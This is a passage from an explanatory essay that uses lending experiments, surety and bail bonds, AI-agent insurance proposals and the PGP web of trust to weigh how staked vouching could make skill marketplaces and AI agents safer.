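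Whether joint liability helps also depends on the kind of failure. Most of the theory concerns borrowers who can't or don't want to repay, and a partner can fix that by paying for them. A partner's payment can't undo the theft of a password. But partners can fix carelessness, which seems to be the main problem with tool servers. If five developers who already work together answered for each other's servers, up to a limit each could afford, one of them could close an open connection while the server's author was on vacation.

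## A South African lender that paid clients when their friends repaid

Someone who stakes money on another person can protect it by choosing that person well or by influencing how they behave afterwards. Group loans mix the two effects, because borrowers choose their partners and then press them to repay. In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) separated the two effects in an experiment with Opportunity Finance South Africa, a lender in KwaZulu-Natal.

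From February 2008 to July 2009, the lender gave each newly approved client one card to pass on to a friend. A friend who brought in the card and got a loan received 40 rand. The client could earn 100 rand (about $12, roughly a day's wage). Loans averaged 3,500 rand, usually ran for nine or ten months and required no collateral. Only the friend owed the money, so a client whose friend defaulted could lose only a bonus.

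### Changing the terms after the choice

On half the cards, the lender offered the client 100 rand if it approved the friend's loan, and on the other half, if the friend repaid on time. Clients with the first kind of card only needed friends who would pass the lender's checks, while those with the second also had a reason to choose friends who would repay and to make sure they did.

After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned the client. It told a random half of the first group that they would get a second 100 rand if the friend repaid. It told a random half of the second group that they could collect their bonus immediately, whether or not the friend repaid. It reminded the remaining clients of their existing terms.

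The lender eventually wrote off these shares of the friends' loans:

| | Client first promised a bonus for approval | Client first promised a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus depended on repayment after the call | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| A bonus depended on repayment after the call | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Comparing the two figures in a column isolates enforcement, because those clients chose their friends under the same promise and only their later incentives differed. Comparing the two figures in the top row isolates screening, because none of those clients still had a bonus to protect. The bottom row is harder to interpret, since a client who expects to pressure a friend may choose someone who gives in easily rather than someone reliable.

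### Pressure worked, but better choices didn't show up

Clients received 4,408 referral cards. Friends brought in 430 of them, and the lender approved 245 loans. Among clients first promised a bonus for approval, adding a repayment bonus cut the share of friends who still owed money at the end of the loan from 20.6% to 9.5%. Among clients first promised a bonus for repayment, 22.6% of friends still owed money when the lender removed that bonus and 15.2% when it kept it.

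Bryan and colleagues also combined all four groups. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Enforcement effect | Screening effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friend paid late at least once | −18.8 (−30.8 to −6.8) | +6.7 (−5.1 to +18.5) |
| Friend owed money at the end | −9.4 (−19.0 to +0.2) | +3.9 (−5.3 to +13.1) |
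| Share of the loan still owed | −12.9 (−23.5 to −2.3) | +5.0 (−5.2 to +15.2) |
| Lender wrote off the loan | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) | +4.0 (−4.0 to +12.0) |

The screening estimates all suggest that screening made repayment worse, but none is statistically significant. They also assume that both promises led clients to choose friends who were equally open to pressure. The top row of the first table doesn't need that assumption, but it covers only 113 loans. Its interval for write-offs runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 17, so screening could have helped as much as enforcement did.

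Clients promised a bonus for repayment did try to choose differently, referring fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. But they may have known nothing useful that the lender didn't. South Africa has good credit bureaus, and this lender required a steady, salaried job. It approved about 55% of referred friends, compared with 23% of walk-in applicants. Clients may have recognized creditworthy friends, but only by noticing things the lender would have checked anyway. Or people with good credit may tend to have friends with good credit.

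The enforcement result is more convincing, though it comes from only 245 loans. Clients probably didn't improve repayment by sharing the bonus with their friends, because the improvement was worth about 500 rand per loan and the bonus was only 100. Some clients may have taken the early payment as a sign that the lender no longer cared about repayment. That could explain the 18.8% in the top right of the first table, but write-offs fell just as sharply in the left-hand column, where nobody got that message.

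The experiment doesn't show whether clients nagged their friends, lent them money or helped in some other way. Whatever they did probably took little money or effort. A client who cut a friend's chance of default by 10 percentage points gained an average of 10 rand, or just over a dollar, which might justify a phone call but wouldn't cover the cost of a code review.

The lender kept the repayment bonus after the experiment. Bryan and colleagues don't claim that it made everyone better off, since some friends may have come under too much pressure.

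### When guarantors put up their own money

The South African clients risked missing a reward rather than losing a deposit. In a simple calculation, missing out on 100 rand is as bad as losing 100 rand, but a bonus doesn't require savings, and nobody ends up poorer by recommending a friend. A deposit might make people try harder, since many mind a loss more than a missed gain, but it could also put them off vouching.

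A Kenyan dairy cooperative tried something closer to staked vouching. *Credit Access, Selection, and Incentives in a Market for Asset-Collateralized Loans* (Jack, Kremer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the cooperative offered 1,804 farmers loans of about $320 for rainwater tanks. Under its standard terms, the borrower deposited a third of the loan and guarantors pledged the rest in cash or shares, and only 2.4% of farmers accepted. When the tank served as most of the collateral, 23.5% accepted if a guarantor also had to pledge about $67, and 44.3% accepted if no guarantor was required.

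After making the loans, the cooperative released a random half of the guarantors who had put up $67 and returned their money. Borrowers finished paying late on 14% of these loans, compared with 6% of the loans that kept a guarantor, but the difference could easily be chance. The evidence of screening was slightly stronger. Of the borrowers whose guarantors the cooperative released, 54% were late at least once, compared with 68% of borrowers who had never needed a guarantor. But the two groups were about equally likely to finish paying late.

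The guarantors had few defaults to prevent. The cooperative deducted payments from farmers' milk income and could take back the tank, but it had to do so for only one of 460 loans. Strict spending caps in a skill marketplace might likewise leave little harm for vouchers to prevent. Requiring vouchers would then keep out many honest authors without making users much safer.

Guarantors seem to have mattered more in South India. In *Cosigners As Collateral*, Klonner and Rai (2009) studied savings clubs whose members paid into a pot each month and bid to receive it. Winners had to keep paying until the club ended, so the company running the clubs asked many of them for cosigners, whose wages it could claim through the courts. For a 25-month club, its guideline was three cosigners for members who won in the first half and two for later winners.

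Klonner and Rai compared winners on either side of this line. Among winners whose jobs the company hadn't verified, the number of cosigners fell by about a third and the share with overdue payments rose by about 8 percentage points. Neither changed significantly among winners with verified jobs. The courts took about four years to collect from cosigners, so the increase reflects what the borrowers themselves paid. But riskier members may have waited for the easier terms, so this evidence can't separate screening from enforcement. The rise was also less clear in the amount of money overdue.

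Without this comparison, cosigners would have looked harmful. Loans with more cosigners defaulted more often, because staff asked riskier borrowers for more cosigners. Similarly, if a marketplace demands larger stakes from riskier authors, the skills with the largest stakes could have the worst records even if the stakes are working.

### Where incentives did improve the choice

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, found better evidence of screening in Kolkata, India. They paid 561 men to solve four logic puzzles, then offered each man money to bring a friend who would be good at the task. Some would get a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others would get 60 rupees plus up to 20 or 50 more, depending on how well the friend did. The median daily income was 110 rupees.

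When the pair arrived, the researchers told both of them that the referrer would get the full bonus regardless of the result. The referrer then had no reason to coach or bribe the friend, so a higher score had to come from a better choice of friend.

On average, the bonus made no difference to friends' scores, but it did raise them for men who had done well on the puzzles themselves. For each standard deviation (a measure of spread) that a man scored above average, the 50-rupee bonus raised his friend's score by about 0.37 standard deviations, compared with a fixed fee. These men seemed to know something about their friends that a résumé wouldn't show, because the effect didn't shrink after accounting for the friends' age, education, job and general test scores.

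Men with low scores, like the others, responded to the money by bringing more coworkers and fewer relatives. Their predictions of how their friends would do were no better than guesses, while high scorers' predictions were informative.

The result depends on how one treats the 28% of men who never brought anyone. Among the friends who came, there was no significant pattern. The pattern appears when Beaman and Magruder correct for who came back by using rainfall, which kept some people at home. It also appears when they count a missing friend as a score of zero, but that is partly because high scorers offered the larger bonus were more likely to bring someone.

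Other studies of hiring disagree about whether referrers help by picking good workers or by giving them a reason to work hard. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran three experiments in an online labor market, probably the closest of these settings to software written by remote strangers. Referred workers performed better than their visible characteristics would predict, especially when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. The researchers found no evidence that referred workers tried harder in order to protect the referrer's standing. Heath (2018), in *Why Do Firms Hire Using Referrals?*, reached the opposite conclusion about garment factories in Bangladesh. She argues that factories use referrals because they can punish the referrer if the new worker performs badly, and her data don't support the idea that referrers pick workers with hidden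 talent.

These differences make some sense. Referrers can help an employer or lender choose better when they know something it doesn't, and they can improve a person's conduct when they have influence over that person and still have time to use it.

### What a software voucher can do after release

A friend's complaint can get a late borrower to catch up, but it can't undo the theft once an author has stolen a password. A stranger who staked money through a marketplace may not know how to reach the author at all. Such a voucher therefore has to earn their fee almost entirely by screening authors beforehand.

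Vouchers may have more to contribute here than they did in South Africa, because skill scanners are much less reliable than credit bureaus. But the Kolkata results suggest choosing vouchers who have shown they can judge code, and making their pay depend on the outcome. A marketplace could test them with decoys before letting them vouch. Testing whether they can judge character would be harder. The Kolkata referrers only had to predict who was good at puzzles, and none of these experiments measured whether people can tell which of their colleagues would steal.

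A voucher should have to leave its stake locked after launch, even if it has no influence over the author. The researchers in Kolkata could drop the performance condition at the last minute because nobody expected them to. If a marketplace routinely returned stakes on launch day, vouchers would soon learn that a bad choice cost them nothing.

A marketplace could give a voucher real power over a skill by requiring the voucher's signature on every new version. This might stop a thief who had taken over the author's account from publishing a malicious update. It wouldn't have stopped AIR from changing its test skill, because that skill loaded material from another site. The requirement would also let the voucher delay an urgent security fix or demand money to approve it.

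Checking 25 updates a year at $20 each would also cost $500, while the voucher with a $1,000 stake in the earlier example could expect to lose only $20 a year to slashing. Without a fee for each review, the voucher would do better to sign everything unread.

Publicly withdrawing an endorsement is easier. The threat of withdrawal might influence an author who depends on future sales, much as a friend's disapproval might influence a borrower. Withdrawal would protect existing users only if their software checked for it before running the skill.

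A voucher who can change the code can fix the author's careless mistakes, but giving an outsider that permission creates another account for attackers to steal. It would be safer to let the voucher propose a fix for the author to accept, though that doesn't help if the author has disappeared. Colleagues who maintain the project together can already change the code, so they can vouch for each other without adding to the risk.

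## Surety bonds: professional guarantors with money at risk

Friends, neighbors and colleagues can vouch only for the few people they know, but surety companies investigate strangers and vouch for them in exchange for a fee. They have backed building contractors this way for more than a century, so they are the best existing model of a professional guarantor.

A surety bond has three parties. The principal is the firm that owes an obligation, such as a contractor building a school. The obligee is the party owed that obligation, such as the town that ordered the school. The surety guarantees the obligation up to a fixed sum. On a skill marketplace, the author would be the principal, the user the obligee and the voucher the surety.

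Public contracts create much of the demand for surety bonds. The US procurement rule *28.102-1 General* requires two bonds on nearly all federal construction contracts above $150,000. A performance bond guarantees that the work is finished, and a payment bond protects workers, subcontractors and suppliers.

### From application to recovery

Suppose a contractor wants to build a school for $2 million and the town requires a performance bond for the full price. The surety's underwriters read the contractor's accounts, ask its bank about its credit, and check whether it has finished a job this large before. If they are satisfied, the contractor signs an indemnity agreement promising to repay whatever the surety pays out, plus the surety's costs. The contractor's owners usually sign personally too. The surety then issues the bond for a premium of, say, 1%, or $20,000.

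After the town has paid $1.2 million, the contractor runs out of money and its crews stop work. The town declares a default and makes a claim. The surety investigates, because the contractor may have stopped for a good reason, such as the town withholding money it owed. If the claim is valid, the surety can pay the town, hire another builder or finance the original contractor to finish the job. On federal projects it often does the last of these, advancing money to the contractor or paying the subcontractors directly, according to the law firm Williams Kastner.

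A new builder wants $1.1 million to finish the school. The town has $800,000 that it hasn't paid out, so the surety adds $300,000. The surety also spends $40,000 on the investigation. It then demands $340,000 from the contractor and its owners under the indemnity agreement and recovers $200,000. The remaining loss of $140,000 uses up the premiums from seven bonds of this size.

Insurance and a locked stake would divide the same loss differently:

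| | Surety bond | Insurance | Contractor's own locked stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town receives | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Contractor and its owners bear | $200,000 | Any deductible | $300,000 |
| Guarantor bears | $140,000 | $340,000, less any deductible | Nothing |
| Contractor's cost in a year without a claim | $20,000 | A premium | $100,000 in lost interest |

An insurer expects to pay some claims and normally can't recover the money from its customer. A surety treats its guarantee more like a bank loan and expects its customer, the principal, to repay whatever the surety pays out. The money in a locked stake is always available, but at 5% interest the stake costs five times as much as the bond. The bond is cheaper because the surety's capital backs many contractors at once.

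Indemnity also addresses a weakness of vouching by strangers, which is that an author loses nothing when independent vouchers have to pay. A contractor's owners who have pledged their houses to the surety lose something when it pays, but only if the surety can find them and they still have assets.

Federal rules also allow forms of security that are closer to a locked stake. A contract clause reproduced by the Public Contracting Institute (2023) requires payment protection worth 100% of the contract price until one year after the work ends. If the protection is something other than a bond or escrow agreement, the contracting officer can hold the money as soon as a supplier alleges in writing that it hasn't been paid, until the dispute ends. That protects suppliers quickly but lets an unproven accusation tie up a contractor's funds. The extra year would suit software, where harm can take months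 to show.

### Why a surety has reason to check

A surety has much more to gain from checking than a small voucher does. A town is almost certain to notice an unfinished school, so if a closer look at the contractor cut the risk of default from 4% to 2%, it would save the surety an average of $6,800 (2% of $340,000). The voucher with a $1,000 stake in the earlier example would have saved $10.

If the surety expected to recover $200,000 from the contractor, the saving would fall to $2,800. Indemnity therefore reduces the surety's reason to check the contractor, while giving the contractor more reason to behave. But underwriters can't rely on recoveries, because an insolvent contractor often has little left to collect.

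A surety also has better access to financial information than most vouchers. A contractor will show the surety its accounts because it can't win large public jobs without a bond. It needs another bond for the next job, so the surety sees new accounts regularly and can refuse to issue more bonds. State regulators license sureties and examine their finances. The US Treasury lists the companies whose bonds federal agencies may accept, and generally limits each company to bonds no larger than a tenth of its capital and surplus, unless another company shares the risk.

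One conflict of interest remains. The contractor chooses and pays the surety that the town relies on, and the surety saves money whenever it rejects a claim. If the town disagrees with a rejection, it has to sue.

### What the premiums pay for

Merchants Bonding's *2025 Annual Report* lists premiums of $305.1 million and a market share of 2.6%, which implies total surety industry premiums of about $12 billion a year. Industry losses were 20.5% of premiums in the first nine months of 2025 and between 10.8% and 17.8% in each of the previous four years. The comparable figure for all US property and casualty insurance in 2025 was 57.0%, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

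At a 1% premium and a loss rate of 20.5%, sureties lose about $2 for every $1,000 they guarantee. Most of the premium goes to expenses and profit. At Merchants Bonding in 2025, losses took 2.6% of premiums, while expenses, including underwriting, took 70.5%. The rating agency AM Best calculated a net profit margin of 45.6% for the industry in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*.

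Low losses could reflect good screening and successful recoveries, or they could mean that sureties charge too much or resist valid claims. The totals can't separate these explanations. The figures also come from good years for builders. AM Best's *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for U.S. Surety Insurers* warned that public spending could stall after the federal infrastructure law expired in September 2026, and contractors are more likely to fail when work is scarce.

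### Bail bonds and runaway defendants

The most detailed evidence on professional guarantors comes from American courts. A defendant who can't afford bail can pay a bond dealer to guarantee it. If the defendant misses court, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to bring them back before forfeiting the bail.

*The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) describes how bail bond dealers protect themselves by taking collateral, asking relatives to cosign, and reminding defendants of their court dates. They may also remind a defendant's mother, who could lose her house. Dealers say they need 95% of their clients to show up in court to break even.

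The study used records of felony defendants from about 40 jurisdictions, collected between 1988 and 1996. Judges hadn't assigned types of release at random, so Helland and Tabarrok first used the charge, criminal record, previous missed court dates, age, sex, county and year to estimate each defendant's chance of getting each type. They then matched defendants who had almost the same estimated chance but got different types of release.

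The table shows the raw rates, then the matched difference for dealers' clients in percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Type of release | Missed court | Still missing a year later, among those who missed court | Dealers' effect on missing court | Dealers' effect on still being missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond dealer | 17% | 21% | – | – |
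| Promise to return | 26% | 32% | −7.3 (−9.0 to −5.6) | −17.0 (−20.9 to −13.1) |
| Small deposit with the court | 21% | 33% | −3.9 (−6.3 to −1.5) | −15.5 (−21.2 to −9.8) |
| Full bail in cash | 20% | 40% | +1.7 (−1.0 to +4.4) | −25.6 (−33.8 to −17.4) |

The comparison with cash bail is the most relevant to vouching. A defendant who pays the full amount in cash resembles an author who posts a bond, while a dealer resembles an outside voucher. Among matched defendants, the two arrangements were about equally good at getting people to court. But when a defendant fled, only the dealer had a financial reason to pursue them. In the raw figures, about 8% of defendants on cash bail missed court and stayed missing for a year, compared with under 4% of dealers' clients.

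Dealers may have chosen more reliable clients. Helland and Tabarrok tested this by looking at arrests for new crimes, which they assumed dealers didn't influence. Dealers' clients were no less likely to be rearrested than the defendants they were matched with, which suggests they weren't more law-abiding to begin with. But a person's risk of committing another crime may not be a good predictor of their risk of flight.

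A second test covered defendants who had been released from jail on a promise to return and then arrested again. About 8% of those released the second time on another promise became fugitives from the first case, compared with 1.49%, according to the paper's table, of those released through a bond dealer. The difference is large, but only 134 people were released through a dealer, so 1.49% is probably two fugitives.

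The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which collected the data, warned in its *Data Advisory* (2010) against using it to judge whether one form of release works better than another. The records lack information on jobs, income, community ties, drug use and mental health, all of which could affect both how people get out and whether they return. Matching can't correct for these unrecorded factors. Still, the effect on fugitives is large and has a simple explanation, so bail bond dealers probably do bring more people back. The smaller effect on missed court dates is less certain.

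There is also some evidence that dealers judge risk well. Helland and Tabarrok cite a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in 1990, in which Ian Ayres and Joel Waldfogel found that courts set higher bail for minority defendants than for white defendants, but dealers charged minority defendants lower rates. This suggests that judges had set bail for minority defendants too high for their risk of flight.

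Bail bond dealers have powers that no software voucher would want or get. Their agents can enter a client's home without a warrant and take the client across state lines. Commercial bail also burdens poor people most, and four states had banned it by 2004. A marketplace could borrow the dealers' less drastic methods, such as collecting an author's real name and asking for a cosigner whose opinion the author cares about.

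Evidence on construction bonds is weaker. In *The Economic Value of Surety Bonds* (2022), the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported that unbonded projects were up to ten times as likely to default as bonded ones. The industry's trade association commissioned the study, and the bonds were not randomly assigned. Sureties turn away weak contractors, who may then take unbonded work, so a large gap in default rates would appear even if bonds did nothing to improve contractors' conduct. A bond is still useful to someone choosing a contractor, because it shows that the firm passed the surety's check.

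### Bonds that don't cover the damage

A bond can be far too small to cover the loss it guarantees. In *Oil and Gas* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land. Operators must plug their wells and restore the land, and the bond is supposed to pay if they don't. In 2018 the government held bonds averaging $2,122 per well, but cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 to $145,000. Even at the lower cost, 84% of the bonds that GAO could link to wells were probably too small.

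The main reason was that most bonds were at the legal minimum, which the government had set in the 1950s and 1960s and never adjusted for inflation. A company could also cover many wells with one bond. In 2024 the government raised the minimum for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000. A skill author's bond could become too small much faster as more people use the skill.

Regulators let some financially strong coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay for cleaning up their mines with no outside guarantor. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reports that three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion of these promises outstanding. A self-bond is least reliable when the company is going bankrupt, which is when regulators are most likely to need it. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending the practice.

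Guarantors can also pledge poor assets. Federal contractors may use an individual as surety instead of a company. In *Tip Top Construction v. United States* (2009), an appeals court upheld an agency's decision to reject a bond that an individual surety had backed with a share of a coal stockpile. Congress passed a law in 2015 requiring individual sureties to deposit government-backed securities instead. A marketplace would face a similar problem if someone vouched for an agent by staking a token they had created themselves.

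Strict standards exclude some capable firms. A new contractor with little collateral and no record of large jobs may not get a bond, and without a bond it can't build that record. For federal contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, officials must offer at least two kinds of payment protection and give particular consideration to letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. But a firm also needs good credit to get a letter of credit.

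The US Small Business Administration tries to help by covering 80% or 90% of a surety's losses on eligible small contractors, but this reduces the surety's own stake. Under a 90% guarantee, the closer look at the school contractor that was worth $6,800 to the surety would be worth $680. A marketplace that subsidized those who vouch for newcomers would face the same tradeoff and would probably have to pay for some of the checks itself.

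### One fault and a hundred claims

A surety's capital can back many bonds because contractors rarely all fail together. AI agents are more likely to fail together, since many run on the same models and libraries.

A guarantor that backs 100 agents for $10,000 each has promised $1 million. If it holds $100,000 in reserve, it can pay only ten claims in full. If each agent has a 4% chance of a valid claim in a year and the failures are unrelated, the guarantor can expect four claims that year, and the chance of more than ten is only about 0.2%. With eleven claims, it could still pay 91 cents on the dollar.

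Now suppose each agent has a 3% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in a shared model or library makes all 100 fail. Each agent's total risk is still about 4%, so the average number of claims hardly changes. But about once a century, users will claim $1 million and receive only 10% of it. The average amount of unpaid claims rises from about $30 a year to about $9,000.

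The guarantor's record won't reveal this, because it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a shared failure, and during that time it would pay every claim in full. The Treasury's limit on large bonds wouldn't help either, because each $10,000 guarantee is exactly a tenth of the reserve, which the limit allows.

A higher premium isn't enough by itself. An extra $90 per agent would match the $9,000 average shortfall, but the guarantor would need a century to save the missing $900,000. It could hold the full $1 million from the start or buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The next table assumes a 5% cost of capital and a reinsurer that charges twice its expected loss.

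| Guarantor's funding | Yearly cost per agent | Paid on a $10,000 claim after a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 reserve | About $360 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 reserve, with reinsurance for the next $900,000 | About $540 | $10,000 |
| $1 million reserve | About $900 | $10,000 |

The guarantor least able to pay can charge the least, partly because it will never have to pay most of the claims from a shared fault. Users who see only "$10,000 guaranteed" would have no reason to pay more for a better-funded guarantor. This is a strong reason to require guarantors to publish their total promises as well as their reserves, and to have someone check both.

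Reinsurance works only if the reinsurer has spread its own risks. If it covered 50 guarantors like this one, and all their agents used the same faulty library, it would owe $45 million at once.

Risk is hard to spread in this market because agents share model providers and tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If the 100 agents followed that pattern, at least 27 would share a provider, and a fault that hit all 27 would lead to $270,000 in claims. The paper also describes a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

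They also give reasons why a shared fault may do less damage than this. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, many developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies patch flaws quickly. Researchers have found most of the known flaws before attackers exploited them at scale. A backup model would keep an agent running through an outage, but it wouldn't recover money the agent had already sent to a thief.

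For now, insurers mostly avoid the problem. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers exclude events such as large outages at model providers and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. Such a policy would pay a user for an isolated mistake but perhaps not for a failure that hit everyone. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes mapping which systems depend on which components and setting separate overall limits for AI losses. A guarantor could use such a map to back no more than, say, ten agents that depend on any one library, but it would find it much harder to limit how many depend on any one model.

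### Specialist guarantors for AI agents

Companies have started to sell insurance for AI agents, while some established insurers are reducing their AI coverage. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies and that specialist cover is still scarce.

Fortune (2025) reports that one specialist, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, bases its approach on AIUC-1, a set of agent safeguards that auditors can check. Another, Klaimee, says it scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about how the customer governs it, and runs more than 100 tests for problems such as data leaks. It promises a result within 24 hours. Even if an agent passed 100 independent tests of the same kind, it could plausibly still fail 3% of the time, and its next update could change that rate.

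Insurers usually price risks from past claims, but those claims quickly become outdated when agents change every few months. Trout and colleagues recommend testing and inspection instead. They cite nuclear power, where insurers rated risks accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and give part of the credit to engineers who inspected the plants. The comparison is encouraging, though power plants change much more slowly than agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

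Charging everyone the same price would drive away the safest customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates that customers using agents for document processing and web automation would subsidize those using them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and would then leave. It proposes basing prices on records of what each agent did. The paper limits this method to agents with a fixed role and permissions, and rules it out for agents that set new goals for themselves.

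*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes the scheme closest to staked vouching. An agent pays a premium to an insurer, which may itself be an AI agent, and the insurer locks up a stake on the agent's behalf. In return, the insurer can see private logs that the agent wouldn't show the public. Specialist insurers could each cover one kind of risk, such as manipulated prompts or unsafe payments, and a "master insurer" could combine their policies and post the final bond.

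A user who suffers a loss files a claim with a small deposit. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can put up a larger deposit, which the insurer has to match, and an adjudicator decides. The loser forfeits its deposit and pays the adjudicator's fee. Hu and Chen argue that insurers will therefore pay valid claims without a hearing, because refusing and losing would cost them more.

They prove that everyone behaves honestly in at least one stable outcome if three conditions hold:

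- 2L + B > F, so that users find it worthwhile to pursue valid claims. L is the user's loss, B the deposit and F the adjudicator's fee.
- The insurer's stake is at least L.
- The agent's deductible plus the value of its future business is greater than its gain from cheating.

The first condition seems to count the user's loss twice. The calculation behind it also has users pay the fee when they win, although the rules say the loser pays. If winners did pay, and the deposit were $50 and the fee $220, a user who had lost $100 would meet the condition but end up $70 worse off by pursuing the claim. The correct test would then be L + B > F. If only losers pay, a valid claim is always worth pursuing, because Hu and Chen assume the adjudicator never makes mistakes.

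The third condition doesn't include the insurer's stake. If the deductible is the $5,000 bond from the earlier invoice example, the author has $15,000 to lose, including reputation, and steals the $50,000 no matter how much the insurer has staked. The insurer compensates the user and recovers only the $5,000. A surety would also pursue the author under an indemnity agreement. If it could collect another $40,000, the author would have $55,000 to lose, and the theft would be unprofitable if detection were certain.

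The second condition matters most for shared faults. If the insurer locks a separate $10,000 for each of 100 agents, it can pay every claim, but it ties up as much capital as the agents would by posting their own bonds. Pooling the money saves capital, but a shared fault can then bankrupt the insurer. Hu and Chen describe insurers that pool capital. They assume these insurers can always pay, and they leave correlated failures to future research. They therefore have not yet shown that the design can be both cheaper than author bonds and safe during a shared fault, when users would need it most.

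Another 2026 proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, combines escrow, underwriting and collateral. Fortune (2026) reports that it was written by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs. In their simulation of 5,000 episodes, underwriting cut users' losses by 24% to 61%, and collateral prevented 15–20% of risky transactions, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*. Stricter underwriting protected users better but hindered more transactions. These results depend on how the simulated agents and underwriters behave, so they are weak evidence of how much real users would save.

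*The Agent Economy* (2026) comes closer to suretyship. One option it considers is compulsory insurance in which the insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from the responsible sponsor or auditor, or from the agent's own stake. Making auditors pay would give them a reason to look carefully, but many would refuse to review anything risky unless the contract capped their liability.

A guarantor also needs evidence before it pays or pursues anyone. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes escrowed payouts triggered by software logs, but logs can't make an anonymous developer repay the money. To recover it, a specialist guarantor would need the developer's legal name, a signed agreement that a court would enforce, and confirmation that the developer had assets to collect. Companies and established developers could meet those terms, but a talented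 newcomer working under a pseudonym would need a cosigner or a locked stake of their own.

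## The PGP web of trust and its revival for AI agents

The web of trust around PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, did not need the legal names, contracts and courts that sureties depend on. Its users vouched for one another free of charge and lost nothing if they were wrong.

### What a signature on a key asserts

PGP gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can use Bob's public key to encrypt a message that only his private key can open. But anyone can also publish a key under Bob's name. If Alice encrypts a message with an impostor's key, the impostor can read it.

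To prevent this, someone who meets Bob can check his identity and compare his key's fingerprint, a code calculated from the key, with the one he reads out. They then sign his key with their own. By signing, they assert only that the key belongs to Bob, not that he is honest, writes safe software or checks other people's identities carefully. *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver* therefore calls the result a "web of certificates" rather than a web of trust.

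Each user makes a separate decision about how far to rely on Bob's signatures and records it privately. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes how GnuPG, a free program that follows the same OpenPGP standard, uses these decisions. By default, GnuPG accepts a key that has one signature from someone the user trusts fully to check identities, or three from people the user trusts marginally. The signers' own keys must be valid, and the chain of signatures from the user to the key can have at most five steps.

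Suppose Alice has checked and signed the keys of Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin. She fully trusts Bob to check other people's identities and marginally trusts Carol, Dan and Erin to do so.

| Key owner | Signers | Does Alice's software accept the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Bob | Yes, because she trusts Bob fully |
| Grace | Carol and Dan | No, because it needs a third marginal signer |
| Heidi | Carol, Dan and Erin | Yes |
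| Ivan | Frank | No, because she hasn't decided whether to trust Frank's checks |

Ivan's key becomes valid if Alice decides to trust Frank fully. Until then, the software treats Frank's key as genuine but ignores his signatures on other people's keys.

This rule protects well against Sybil identities. An attacker could invent 1,000 people who all sign a fake key for Bob, but their signatures don't count unless Alice has chosen to trust some of them. Ulrich and colleagues consider the attack unlikely for this reason. A raw average of ERC-8004 ratings lacks this protection.

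The rule of three works best when signers make mistakes independently. Three signers who all rely on one person's inspection of a passport are no better than one, and the same is true of vouchers who all run the same scanner.

### Whether trust passes from one person to the next

neilbrown (2025), in *Six degrees of separation*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, objects that trust is not transitive. People trust one friend's taste in food and another's judgement of character, and neither kind of trust extends very far to the friends of those friends.

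PGP partly avoids this objection because a signature covers only a narrow claim. Bob doesn't need to share Alice's values to compare a fingerprint correctly. But even a narrow claim becomes less reliable as the chain of signatures grows. If each of five people has a 95% chance of having checked properly, the chance that all five did is only 77%.

Claims about software are much broader. Alice may know that Bob writes safe code but not whether he can spot a malicious skill or whether he reads his friends' skills before praising them. She knows even less about the people Bob recommends. neilbrown advises testing code on the assumption that it has bugs, whoever wrote it.

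AI agents could make long chains more dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, each may pass along any request that breaks no explicit rule. A small misunderstanding can then spread down the chain because no agent questions it.

One remedy is to limit what each endorser can vouch for. The documentation for Sequoia PGP, a newer OpenPGP program, explains how to restrict an endorser to one e-mail domain. A company can then confirm the keys of its own staff, while the software ignores anything the company signs for outsiders.

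### A small core that most users never joined

In December 2009, the public key servers held about 2.7 million keys. Ulrich and colleagues found that only 325,410 of them were valid and had given or received a valid signature. The most useful part was the strongly connected core of 44,952 keys, the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other.

Members of the core could reach one another and about 92,000 keys outside it if they ignored GnuPG's limits. Within five steps, the best-connected key could reach only 40,100 keys in the core, and three-quarters of keys could reach at most 30,500. These figures are upper bounds, because the key servers don't record whose checks each user trusts.

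The average key in the core had about nine signatures, but most keys had only one or two. Most people therefore couldn't use the rule of three and needed a single chain of signers they trusted fully.

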